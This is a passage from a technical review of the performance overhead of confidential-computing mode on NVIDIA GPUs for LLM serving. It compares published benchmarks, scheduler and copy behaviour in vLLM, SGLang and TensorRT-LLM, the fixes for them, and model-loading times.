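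They rented two types of Azure VM, one confidential and one not, each with a 94 GB H100. The baseline had neither SEV-SNP nor confidential mode, so the comparison is closer to the one a customer would make. But the two VMs ran on different physical hosts, and Foschine and colleagues' tests in Google's cloud show that such a pair can differ by more than 10% for reasons unrelated to protection. The steady fall with batch size makes a large random error unlikely here, although one host could still have been consistently faster.

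This agreement with Phala covers only a narrow range of setups, because both groups ran vLLM on an H100 NVL GPU with an AMD EPYC 9V84 processor.

### The same GPU with an Intel host

Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B with vLLM on the same type of H100, but with a fifth-generation Xeon and TDX. They compared a confidential VM with an ordinary one on a single server and took the median of three runs. They published each speed as a multiple of an unprotected baseline that used Hugging Face's library, and dividing the multiples gives the throughput loss:

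| Batch size | 16-bit, 128 tokens | 16-bit, 1,024 tokens | 4-bit, 128 tokens | 4-bit, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| 8 | −4% | −2% | 13% | 9% |
| 32 | 8% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| 128 | 13% | 0% | 5% | 4% |

The published multiples have only one decimal place, so the losses at batch size 128 could be off by several percentage points either way.

The 4-bit model's results fit a nearly fixed overhead well. With one short sequence and no protection, it ran 1.32 times as fast as the 16-bit model. The 16-bit model lost 12% of its speed in confidential mode. If that mode added the same time to both models, the 4-bit model would lose about 15%, and its measured loss was 14%. Compressing a model makes it faster in either mode but increases the percentage of speed lost to protection.

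At batch size 8, the 16-bit model appears to run faster with confidential mode on, probably because the unprotected run was unusually slow. Between batch sizes 4 and 8, the unprotected run's speedup over the Hugging Face baseline fell from 5.9x to 4.7x, while the protected run's speedup fell only from 5.2x to 4.9x. The 4-bit results have no such drop.

### Mozilla's tests under heavy load

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym measured larger losses on a Google Cloud VM with one 80 GB H100. They tested Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

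Their first experiment sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 per second for Mistral and 5 per second for Qwen:

| Average | Mistral, off | Mistral, on | Qwen, off | Qwen, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTFT | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
| Tokens per second, whole server | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
| Tokens per second, each request | 28.5 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 43.9 |

TTFT rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed. Their figures are useful for planning because they equal the extra capacity needed to serve the same traffic, so a service that loses 15.0% of its throughput needs 17.7% more servers.

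The other figures confirm that the waits of several minutes are not a mistake in the units. Subtracting TTFT from the total request time and multiplying by each request's generation speed gives about 1,000 tokens per answer in all four runs. The waits were long because the server was overloaded. Without protection, it could finish about 1.5 Mistral requests or 1.0 Qwen requests per second, and requests arrived five to seven times faster than it could answer them.

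Requests therefore spent nearly all of the measured TTFT waiting in a queue. They wait longer when the server is slower, so most of the rise in TTFT is a result of the throughput loss, not a separate slowdown. The experiment provides little evidence of how much confidential mode slows prefill.

### Saturation and the result at 32 requests

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever another finished. They averaged three trials at each concurrency level. Throughput rises with concurrency until the server reaches its limit, after which extra requests only lengthen the queue.

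Mistral's throughput levelled off at between 80 and 100 requests in both modes. At 100 requests, the server finished 1.54 requests per second without protection and 1.32 with it, a loss of 14%. With protection, Qwen reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second by 32 requests. Its unprotected throughput was still rising, from 0.97 at 32 requests to 1.01 at 40, so the loss grew from 13% to 17%.

If confidential mode slows every request by the same proportion, throughput levels off at a lower value but at the same number of simultaneous requests, as it did for Mistral. Memory might explain why Qwen saturated at fewer requests. At two bytes per weight, Qwen fills about 60 GB of the 80 GB GPU, and confidential mode reserves some of the rest, which leaves less room for the requests' KV caches. Mistral leaves far more memory free. The test points were also eight or more requests apart, so Qwen's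 true shift may have been small.

The difference in saturation makes the TTFT comparison at 32 requests misleading. The median for Qwen was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, a sevenfold difference. The protected server had reached its limit and the other had not. When the number of requests in progress is constant, the average time per request follows from the throughput:

32 / 0.84 = 38 seconds with protection

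32 / 0.97 = 33 seconds without

Requests took about 15% longer overall. At 40 and 50 requests, where both servers had a queue, the gap in median TTFT was only 9.7%. For Mistral, median TTFT was about a fifth lower with protection at 32 and 48 requests, even though throughput was worse. TTFT in a busy server depends heavily on when the scheduler admits each request.

The median can also understate the delay. By the same calculation, Qwen's average request with 40 or 50 requests in progress should have taken about 20% longer with protection, but the median request took 9% longer. Protection may have slowed the slowest requests more than typical ones, but the study reports no figures for them.

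Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity in confidential mode, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. Qwen takes up more memory than Mistral but does less work per token, and each of its users received tokens almost twice as fast. A given delay would be a larger share of Qwen's shorter steps, so the two studies may agree that step length matters.

Confidential mode added about 4.6 milliseconds per token for each Mistral request and 2.9 for each Qwen request, several times what Phala measured. The Mistral baseline was also slow. Each token took 35 milliseconds with only about 50 requests running at once, although an H100 can read the model's weights in about five. Processing prompts and reading the KV cache would account for some of that time. The launch measurements suggest that software that launches kernels one by one could explain both the slow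 baseline and the large overhead. This explanation is a guess, because the study did no profiling and its paper does not name the serving program.

### Irregular traffic and deadlines

Real traffic is rarely steady, and a GPU may have to serve several models in turn. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, simulated these conditions with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on an H100. They allowed only one model on the GPU at a time.

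Each run lasted 20 minutes. Requests arrived at irregular intervals, in bursts with idle periods between them, or at a rate that rose and then fell. The average rate was the same for all three patterns. The group counted how many requests finished within a deadline:

| Deadline | Finished in time, off | Finished in time, on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

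Turning on confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41% and made requests take 25–43% longer. Bursts of requests produced the longest delays and the most missed deadlines.

These losses come from switching models. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests equally fast with confidential computing on or off, but loading it took much longer with it on. The share of time the GPU spent on inference was about 50% higher with confidential computing off, which matches the gain in throughput, but it was still less than half.

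The group also compared four ways of forming batches. The simplest waited until a model's queue reached the size that gave the best throughput. A second added a time limit, so that a partly filled batch could run before its deadline. A third also finished the remaining requests for the current model before loading another. The fourth chose a batch size from the recent arrival rate:

batch size ≤ arrival rate × time available

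The time available is the deadline minus the expected time for loading and processing. Suppose two requests arrive per second, the deadline is 40 seconds, and loading and processing take 10 seconds. A batch can then contain up to 60 requests. If confidential mode adds another 10 seconds to loading, the maximum falls to 40 requests, and the server has to switch models more often to keep up.

The fourth method met the most deadlines because it ran smaller batches sooner, but the other three had considerably higher throughput. An operator with steady demand for one model can avoid most of this loss by leaving the model on the GPU.

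### An 8-bit model on the H200

*EnclaveX* reports the largest performance losses for a single model that stays loaded. The paper comes from TU Dresden, the cloud provider STACKIT and Scontain, which develops the security software the paper tests. It tested Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights on an H200, using TensorRT-LLM 0.17.0, NVIDIA's library for running language models. The host was a pre-production server with Xeon 6900-series processors and TDX, and the baseline was an ordinary VM with confidential mode off. Each prompt and each answer was 128 tokens long.

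The paper reports a throughput overhead of 62.8% at small batches, falling to 35.0% as the batch size rose toward 64. The corresponding increases in time between tokens are 73.9% and 35.2%. If throughput had fallen by 62.8%, the time between tokens would have risen by 169%. The figures are consistent only if the group, like Wang and colleagues, divided the difference in speed by the slower speed. In that case, throughput fell by about 39% at small batches and 26% at large ones.

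TTFT for a single request rose by 38.3% with a 32-token prompt and by 11.2% with a 1,024-token prompt.

*EnclaveX* describes these results as similar to those of Chrapek and colleagues. Losses shrink with larger batches and longer prompts in both studies, but those in *EnclaveX* are several times larger. The paper's claim of "negligible overhead" refers only to the overhead that its additional software layer adds to a confidential VM that already has a confidential GPU.

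The same group timed attestation, which most benchmarks leave out. Checking the VM and the GPU averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds. The verifier ran on the same host and had the certificates ready, so a check over a network would take longer.

### What could explain the spread?

Leaving out the tests that switch models, the results line up as follows:

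| Study | GPU and host | Software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 8B model | H100, AMD | vLLM 0.5.4 | 3–7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, AMD | vLLM 0.8.5 | 4–8% |
| Yang and colleagues, batch size 1 | H100, Intel | vLLM | 10–14% |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed request rate | H100, Intel | Not named | 15–18% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200, Intel | TensorRT-LLM 0.17.0 | 26–39% |

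Differences in how the loss was calculated exaggerate the spread, but the table already corrects for them. Differences in baseline probably matter less. Phala's figures may not include the effect of protecting the CPU, but Chrapek and colleagues included it and found almost the same loss.

Load explains much of the variation in performance loss within each study, but not the differences between studies. In Phala's tests the loss halved from one request to full load, and in most of the other studies larger batches reduced it. Mozilla's server was the most heavily loaded, so it should have had one of the smallest losses, but it did not. Its result is not isolated, since Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14% on fully loaded Hopper GPUs.

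The choice of model accounts for a few percentage points. The *EnclaveX* model has 8-bit weights, which shorten each step, but Yang and colleagues saw the loss rise by only about two points when they went from 16-bit to 4-bit weights with one short sequence. If confidential mode added 0.56 milliseconds per step on the *EnclaveX* server, as it did in Phala's test, a 39% loss would require an unprotected step of less than one millisecond. An H200 needs longer than that just to read 8 GB of weights, so confidential mode must have added more time per step there than in Phala's test.

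The host processor is a more plausible explanation, because both studies with AMD hosts found small losses and all three with Intel hosts found larger ones. The two most closely matched tests are Phala's and Yang and colleagues', which used the same GPU model, nearly identical language models and vLLM. With one sequence at 16-bit precision, the losses were about 7% on AMD and 10–12% on Intel. TDX could cause some of that gap, since calls that leave the VM slow down more under TDX than under SEV-SNP. Yang and colleagues also held their processor at 2.1 GHz, which would lengthen any work on the CPU. Verma and Drean measured an 8% loss for the 8B model on an H200 in a TDX system, so an Intel host does not always mean a large loss.

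In April 2026, Intel published a study called *Confidential AI Performance with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Intel describes it as a framework, supported by experiments, for predicting and reducing the overhead on GPUs that use bounce buffers. The description includes no overhead figure or comparison with AMD.

Of these differences, only software is known to change the loss by as much as the whole spread. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 35–39% with a scheduling feature of the serving program SGLang turned on, and about 2% with it off. Yin and Wang tested a version of vLLM on a B300 and found that its default scheduling shortened each step by about three milliseconds without protection but lengthened it by about four with protection. NVIDIA has also adapted TensorRT-LLM to confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that, with a 2026 version, confidential mode added as little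 as 1% to the time between tokens, although they used Blackwell GPUs and larger models than *EnclaveX* did. The old version of TensorRT-LLM is therefore the most likely reason for the *EnclaveX* losses, and rerunning the test on the same server with a current version would show whether it is.

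## Profiling and single-change tests: serving software on one GPU

Two studies from 2026 traced much of the performance loss on a single GPU to what the serving program does between decode steps. Yin and Wang profiled and modified vLLM on a B300, and Asad and Grunseid compared patched and unpatched versions of SGLang on a B200.

### How decode steps overlap

A serving program's scheduler runs on the CPU and decides which requests run in the next step. Before each step, it reserves space in the KV cache, builds lists that the GPU uses to find each request's data, and starts the computation. Afterwards, it reads back one new token per request and checks whether any answer is complete.

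If the GPU waited while the scheduler did this, it would be idle for part of every step. SGLang's overlap scheduler therefore prepares the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang. The scheduler has to do this before the token that the next step needs exists. One solution, described in the documentation of another serving program, xLLM, is to put in a placeholder token, reserve the memory, and swap in the real token when the scheduler launches the step.

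This overlap depends on asynchronous copies. Normally the scheduler requests a copy of the new tokens and the call returns at once, before the GPU has computed them. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the same call blocks the CPU thread until the transfer is complete. Verma and Drean point out that the copy itself is tiny. Performance suffers because the scheduler is stuck in the call when it should be preparing the next step.

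The timeline below assumes 24 milliseconds of GPU work per step and 3 milliseconds of preparation, close to what Yin and Wang measured for a 27-billion-parameter model:

| Time | Overlap works | Copy blocks the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0–24 ms | GPU computes step 1; scheduler prepares step 2 | GPU computes step 1; scheduler waits inside the copy call |
| 24–27 ms | GPU computes step 2; scheduler prepares step 3 | GPU is idle; scheduler prepares step 2 |
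| 27–48 ms | GPU finishes step 2 | GPU computes step 2; scheduler waits again |
| 48–51 ms | GPU computes step 3 | GPU finishes step 2 |

Each step now takes 27 milliseconds instead of 24, which reduces throughput by 11%. For a small model with a step of 5.5 milliseconds, the same 3 extra milliseconds would reduce throughput by 35%.

### Where vLLM spent the extra time

Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 8-bit weights, while vLLM handled 128 requests at once. Prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens each. Once the server had warmed up, confidential mode reduced throughput by 26%, from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, and raised TPOT from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds.

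They used PyTorch's profiler to time every copy operation and grouped the results by the code that made the call:

| Type of copy | Calls | Average, off | Average, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the GPU, with a newly allocated buffer | 1,138 | 31.7 µs | 1,389 µs |
| Into an existing buffer | 2,628 | 25.1 µs | 31.0 µs |
| Input preparation | 260 | 18.2 µs | 18.4 µs |
| Attention | 192 | 27.0 µs | 27.8 µs |

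The copies with newly allocated buffers account for almost the entire slowdown:

1,138 × (1,389 − 31.7) µs = 1.54 s, out of 1.56 s lost

vLLM makes six of these copies per step, to send the GPU small lists of indexes. The profile therefore covers about 190 steps, and the six copies add about 8.1 milliseconds to each. That is close to the 8.7-millisecond rise in TPOT.

The profile shows clearly where the delay occurs, but not why such small copies take so long. Even Yin and Wang's high estimate of 330 microseconds per crossing is only about a quarter of the 1,389-microsecond average for these calls. The rest is probably time spent waiting, either for other transfers or for the GPU to finish earlier work. The average could also come from one long wait and five short ones in each step.

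Yin and Wang then changed vLLM one piece at a time to test possible causes:

| Change | Effect on TPOT |
|---|---|
| Combine two index copies into one | −1.0 ms |
| Reuse one pinned buffer instead of allocating new ones | +0.7 ms |
| Remove the extra CUDA stream and the waits for it | −0.7 ms |
| Reuse buffers and run everything on the default stream | −0.5 ms |
| Capture the step in a full CUDA graph | Slightly worse |

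None of these changes came close to recovering 8.7 milliseconds. If allocation had caused the delay, reusing a pinned buffer would have removed most of it, so allocation is not the main problem. Full graph capture didn't remove most of the delay either, which is evidence against slow kernel launches as the main cause on this server.

### Turning the overlap off

The change that worked was a setting. vLLM has an option, `--no-async-scheduling`, that makes the scheduler finish one step completely before preparing the next. Yin and Wang ran the same model with and without it, on the B300 and on an H200:

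| GPU | Scheduling | Off, tokens/s | On, tokens/s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Overlapped (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| B300 | Synchronous | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |
| H200 | Overlapped (default) | 3,497 | 3,106 | 11.2% |
| H200 | Synchronous | 3,174 | 3,133 | 1.3% |

With synchronous scheduling, confidential mode added 0.36 milliseconds per token on the B300, so the copies that took over a millisecond each in the profile must have become much faster. This supports the idea that most of the copy time in the profile was spent waiting.

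Changing the setting recovers 57% of the original gap. Yin and Wang describe the remaining gap to 4,522 tokens per second as the ordinary slowdown from synchronous scheduling, since an unprotected server that schedules synchronously slows down too. This is a fair account of the cause, but an unprotected server would normally keep the overlap, so a customer who moves to a protected B300 and changes the setting still loses 9.2%.

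On the H200, the overlap stops helping in confidential mode but does no harm, with practically equal throughputs of 3,106 and 3,133 tokens per second. On the B300, it made each step about 4 milliseconds longer than with synchronous scheduling. Yin and Wang attribute this to the overhead of managing several streams whose transfers cannot run in parallel. However, their patch that removed the extra stream saved only 0.7 milliseconds, so the cause of the slowdown is still unclear.

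The size of the harm is uncertain as well, because each B300 figure comes from a single run. Yin and Wang repeated the comparison at 128 requests on newly created VMs and got 3,629 tokens per second with overlap, 3,856 without it and 4,653 with protection off. Turning overlap off therefore recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 57% in the original comparison. At 512 requests, overlapped and synchronous scheduling performed almost equally, at 5,026 and 5,004 tokens per second. We can safely conclude that overlap no longer helps vLLM in confidential mode, but turning it off may not always bring a large gain.

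### Why one model shows both 13% and 26%

Yin and Wang also report a 13.0% loss for Qwen3.6-27B on the B300, from 3,302 to 2,873 tokens per second. They explain that this figure averages over a whole benchmark, including start-up, while the 26% covers only the steady period after warm-up. Including time that is the same in both modes makes the percentage loss smaller.

That explains only part of the difference. Adding enough constant time per token to lower the unprotected speed from 5,070 to 3,302 would reduce the loss from 26% to 19%. Some other difference between the runs must account for the remaining drop to 13%, and Yin and Wang say that the configurations differed. The scheduling test, which had a loss of 21.5%, used a third configuration of the same model.

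Their other single-GPU results on the B300 vary even more:

| Model | Type | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | Mixture of experts | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 128 requests at once | Dense | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mixture of experts | 36–41% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash with speculative decoding | Mixture of experts | 23–59% |

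The 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120B was measured on a server with spare capacity. Requests arrived slowly enough for the server to keep up in both modes, so throughput matched the arrival rate. The figure is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how many GPUs a busy service needs.

### The worker thread and the "92%" claim

Synchronous scheduling loses the overlap. Yin and Wang tried to restore it with a patch of about 30 lines that moves the blocking copy to a second CPU thread, the worker. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but other threads can run while one waits inside a CUDA call. The main thread can then prepare and launch the next step while the worker waits for the copy to finish.

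The abstract of their paper states that this "recovers up to 92%" of the gap, and Yin and Wang repeat on a summary page that it recovers up to 92% of lost performance. Their measurements don't support that:

| Requests at once | Off | On, default | On, worker thread | Share of normal speed | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4,653 | 3,629 | 3,942 | 85% | 31% |
| 512 | 6,020 | 5,026 | 5,518 | 92% | 49% |

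At 512 requests, the patched server reached 92% of normal throughput, compared with 83% without the patch, so the worker thread closed about half of the gap. A Phala blog post accurately describes the same run as within 8.3% of the normal result.

Yin and Wang lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the run, and they label the result provisional. They also ported the idea to an H200, where it raised protected throughput by 6–7% at every load from 64 to 512 requests. This is good evidence that the worker thread helps, though by less than the headline figure suggests.

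### SGLang on a B200

Asad and Grunseid found a larger loss when running the small dense model Qwen3-8B on SGLang 0.5.13. They compared Qwen3-8B with Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which uses a design called Mamba in some of its layers. SGLang turns off the overlap for Nemotron because each update of the model's internal state depends on the previous step.

| Model | Requests at once | Off, tokens/s | On, tokens/s | Loss |
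|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron, overlap off | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| Nemotron, overlap off | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% |
| Nemotron, overlap off | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |

Larger batches did not reduce the loss for Qwen3-8B. Confidential mode added about 2.2 milliseconds to the average step at 16 requests and 3.7 at 64, calculating step time as the number of requests divided by the throughput. The scheduler has more requests to update after each step when the batch is larger, so the GPU probably sits idle for longer.

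The comparison changes the model as well as the overlap, and Nemotron's steps are much longer, but step length alone cannot explain the result. At 64 requests, confidential mode added 2.8 milliseconds to Qwen3-8B's TPOT. If it had added the same to Nemotron's 21.8 milliseconds, the loss would have been about 11% instead of 1.7%. Running Qwen3-8B with the overlap turned off would have been a cleaner test.

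For Nemotron, confidential mode added 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds per token at all three loads. Yin and Wang measured nearly the same overhead, 0.36 milliseconds, with synchronous scheduling on a different GPU, model and serving program. About a third of a millisecond per step may therefore be typical of current Blackwell servers without the overlap. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remainder to a fixed encryption set-up of about 11 microseconds, but that is about thirty times too small to explain it.

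### Three patches

Asad and Grunseid then applied a set of patches to SGLang, based on work by NVIDIA:

- A worker thread takes over the copy that reads back each step's tokens, as in Yin and Wang's patch.
- The program stops requesting pinned memory. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode* supports Yang and colleagues' explanation that the driver for unified memory handles copies from such buffers.
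- The autotuner reads the GPU's global clock instead of the usual timers.

NVIDIA lists the worker thread, the new timer and CUDA graphs for prefill as improvements for SGLang. The prefill graphs help whether or not confidential mode is on. With 16 requests on Nemotron, they cut TTFT from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds with the mode off and from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds with it on.

With the patches, Asad and Grunseid measured losses between −0.2% and 0.6% on a single B200, for 1 to 32 simultaneous requests with 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length at 32 requests, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, for 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. They suggest that long texts involve more traffic between the CPU and GPU in each step, but they did not trace it. The loss is therefore under 1% for short chats but not for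 every workload.

These patched runs used Qwen2.5-72B with 4-bit weights, whose steps take longer than those of the 8-billion-parameter model in the unpatched runs. Longer steps would have reduced the percentage even without patches. A measurement on one GPU is stronger evidence, because the patches cut TPOT from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model, but both figures are close to those for Qwen3-8B at 64 requests, which took 5.48 milliseconds per token without protection.

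The measurements do not show how much each patch contributes. The worker thread probably matters most, because losses were small for Nemotron, which ran without the patches and had no overlap to lose.

### Power draw

A GPU that waits for the scheduler uses less power. With Qwen3-8B at 64 requests, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% in confidential mode, and power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. For Nemotron at the same load, power fell only from 728 to 712 watts.

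Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use, which is true per second but not always per token. Dividing power by throughput shows that Qwen3-8B uses 29% more energy per token with protection on, 0.080 joules compared with 0.062. For Nemotron the two figures are practically equal. Low power draw on a confidential GPU that is handling requests is thus a warning sign that the serving software is leaving it idle for part of the time.

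### vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM compared

Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on a single B300 with unmodified vLLM and with versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode. Across their Blackwell tests, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by anywhere from about 1% with adapted software to about 30% with vLLM under heavy load, and by more under light load. Most data points come from one run per mode, but Verma and Drean took medians where they repeated the Gemma runs.

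For vLLM they also give throughput with eight requests at once:

| Prompt and answer length | Off, tokens/s | On, tokens/s | Loss | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 128 tokens | 569.3 | 444.1 | 22.0% | 4.0 ms |
| 8,192 and 512 tokens | 272.4 | 242.4 | 11.0% | 3.6 ms |

The last column is the eight requests divided by the throughput. The added time is nearly the same in both workloads, so the loss is smaller with long texts only because the steps take longer.

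Speculative decoding roughly tripled the single-GPU overhead, from 21–26% to about 70%. The server guesses several tokens ahead using a method that takes little compute, then has the main model check them all in one step. Verma and Drean attribute the increase to extra exchanges between the CPU and GPU. A service that uses speculative decoding to reduce latency should test whether it still helps in confidential mode.

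In an independent university study, *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park, Thans and colleagues (2026) found throughput losses of 1–13% with vLLM and 3–66% with SGLang on machines with AMD and Intel processors. These results appear to reverse the ranking above, but the two are compatible if the study's SGLang lacked the patches, as the unpatched version on the B200 also lost more than a third of its throughput. The name of a serving program is therefore a poor guide to its overhead without the version and settings.

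Park and colleagues found that some other optimizations backfire. Using PyTorch's compiler to combine kernels sped up both programs with confidential mode off but slowed SGLang with it on. They attribute this to SGLang's use of fixed graphs and aggressive autotuning, and unreliable timers may have contributed. Chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces so that other requests can run in between, increased the overhead because each piece requires another round of encrypted communication.

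### Why faster GPUs lose more

Yin and Wang report that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300. A faster GPU shortens the computation but not the CPU's copies and scheduling, so the percentage lost rises.

The numbers fit this explanation reasonably well. If protection added 8.7 milliseconds to a step on the RTX card, as it did on the B300, a 10% loss would mean that a step took about 78 milliseconds unprotected and 87 protected. The protected B300 step took 30.2 milliseconds, so the B300 would be 2.9 times as fast. Yin and Wang measured ratios between 1.55 and 3.80 across matched protected workloads, but the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, so the hardware was not the only difference.

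Speed explains less of the gap in losses between the H200 and the B300. Without protection, the B300 was only 1.29 times as fast on Qwen3.6-27B. Shortening the H200's steps by that factor would raise its loss from 11% to about 14%, well below the 21.5% measured on the B300. The rest corresponds to the harm from overlapped scheduling, which appeared only on the B300. Slower kernel launches on Blackwell may also contribute, although both GPUs lost only about 1% with synchronous scheduling.

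### What remains for mixture-of-experts models

Synchronous scheduling helped less with a mixture-of-experts model. On the B300, it raised the protected throughput of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. Yin and Wang put the remaining loss at about 5% relative to an unprotected server that also uses synchronous scheduling, but the loss is 19% relative to an unprotected server with default scheduling, which reaches 5,282 tokens per second.

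They attribute the 5% to how these models choose experts for each token, which they say adds small crossings to every step that no scheduling change can remove. This is plausible, but they published a detailed profile only for the dense model. The mixture-of-experts model also uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so a given delay may be a larger share of its step.

Nemotron, also a mixture-of-experts model, lost only 1.7–2.8% with SGLang. It uses about four times as many parameters per token, and SGLang had captured its decode steps in CUDA graphs. A remaining loss of 5% is therefore not inherent in the mixture-of-experts design, though it may be typical of small models of this kind in vLLM.

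### Which fixes are in released software

TensorRT-LLM was the first of the three programs to include several of the fixes. Hansen (2026) contributed the replacement timer in *add globaltimer-based timing backend for autotuner profiling*, which NVIDIA merged on February 27, 2026. TensorRT-LLM selects this timer automatically when it detects confidential mode. By March, NVIDIA's *Releases* list for TensorRT-LLM also included a worker thread for speculative decoding. But NVIDIA still labelled the 1.3.0 series a pre-release at the end of July 2026, so operators who installed only stable versions may not have had these changes.

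SGLang users had to add patches themselves, at least up to version 0.5.13. NVIDIA's published benchmark added one patch to SGLang 0.5.12 and another to the FlashInfer kernel library. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was "not yet standard" in released serving programs. FlashInfer now applies the timer fix automatically in confidential mode, according to Smithery's *Guide for benchmarking FlashInfer kernels with CUPTI timing*.

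For vLLM, the simplest remedy is still to turn off the overlap. According to the release notes for version 0.11.1, overlapped scheduling would become the default in the next release. In July 2026, vLLM's source documentation still described reading back tokens with non-blocking copies on a separate CUDA stream, the pattern that blocks in confidential mode. Version 0.25.0, from the same month, made a rewritten execution path the default for dense models, so measurements from versions 0.21 and 0.22 may no longer apply exactly. Verma and Drean are working on their own changes to vLLM, which cut the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments.

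These changes are still needed with NVIDIA's driver 595.71.05. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and NVIDIA all used that version, and the losses ranged from about 1% with adapted software to more than 30% without it. Verma and Drean expect later drivers to do some of what the adapted software does now. A longer-term solution is TDISP, a standard that would let a GPU read and write a confidential VM's memory directly, with hardware encryption on the link. It would remove the bounce buffer and therefore the reason for the blocked copies, but it needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system.

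## Bulk-transfer experiments: loading models, switching models and restoring the KV cache

A normal decode step sends very little data between the CPU and the GPU, so waiting matters more than bandwidth. Some jobs do send gigabytes, and the roughly fivefold drop in copy speed can then matter directly:

- At start-up, the server copies all of a model's weights to the GPU.
- A GPU that several models share has to load weights again at every switch.
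- If a model is larger than GPU memory, some of its weights stay in main memory and cross the link each time the model runs.
- When the KV cache outgrows the GPU, the server can move part of it to main memory and copy it back later.

### The minimum time to load 59 GiB

GPT-OSS-120B takes up 59 GiB, or 63.4 GB. Dividing that by the copy speeds that Yin and Wang measured on the B300 gives the shortest possible load through one CUDA context:

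63.4 GB / 55.5 GB/s = 1.1 s with confidential mode off

63.4 GB / 11.3 GB/s = 5.6 s with it on

Encryption on the link should therefore add about 4.5 seconds. Loading the model with vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds. Even if the loader made 10,000 copies, each with the 330-microsecond delay that Yin and Wang estimate, the delays would add only 3.3 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have been spent on something other than encrypted copies to the GPU.

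Yin and Wang tried four faster methods, all in confidential mode:

| Loading method | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Default (safetensors) | 287.1 s | 0.2 GB/s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s | 1.1 GB/s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| Eight parallel contexts, kept open | 20.0 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| Eight contexts, prepared in advance | 8.4 s | 7.6 GB/s |

Using eight threads saved 230 seconds. Extra threads do not speed up encrypted copies within one context, so the gain probably came from reading and unpacking the 15 weight files in parallel. The fastsafetensors library saved another 20 seconds. It copies weight files in large blocks and separates them into individual tensors on the GPU, which avoids much of the CPU handling.

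Encrypted copies do speed up when spread across contexts, and the last two methods rely on this. Eight workers, each with its own context, send different parts of the model at once. The loader then copies the weights within the GPU to the places where vLLM expects them. On the RTX Pro 6000 these internal copies ran at 27–33 GB/s, so copying the whole model within the GPU would take about two seconds.

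Opening eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, closing them took 3.9, and allocating their pinned buffers took 0.3. A simpler version that opened a context for each weight file took 254 seconds, barely faster than the default. Keeping eight contexts open for the whole load avoided most of that time. The fastest version also opened them before the load began and closed them in the background afterwards.

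Yin and Wang do not break down the time it takes to open a context. Each context needs GPU memory, buffers that the host can read and access to a limited set of secure copy channels. On an H100, Yang and colleagues found that allocating GPU memory took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode and freeing it took 10.5 times as long, which probably accounts for part of the delay.

The 8.4 seconds excludes the 9.4 seconds of opening, closing and allocation, so an operator gets the full benefit only if that work overlaps with other start-up tasks. Yin and Wang also label this result "warm", which suggests that the weight files were already in the VM's memory. A first start would then have to wait for the disk as well. The loader averaged 7.6 GB/s, although they write that it approaches the 34 GB/s bandwidth limit of several processes together. Its average is below even the limit for one context,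 so at least some of the remaining time is still spent on other work.

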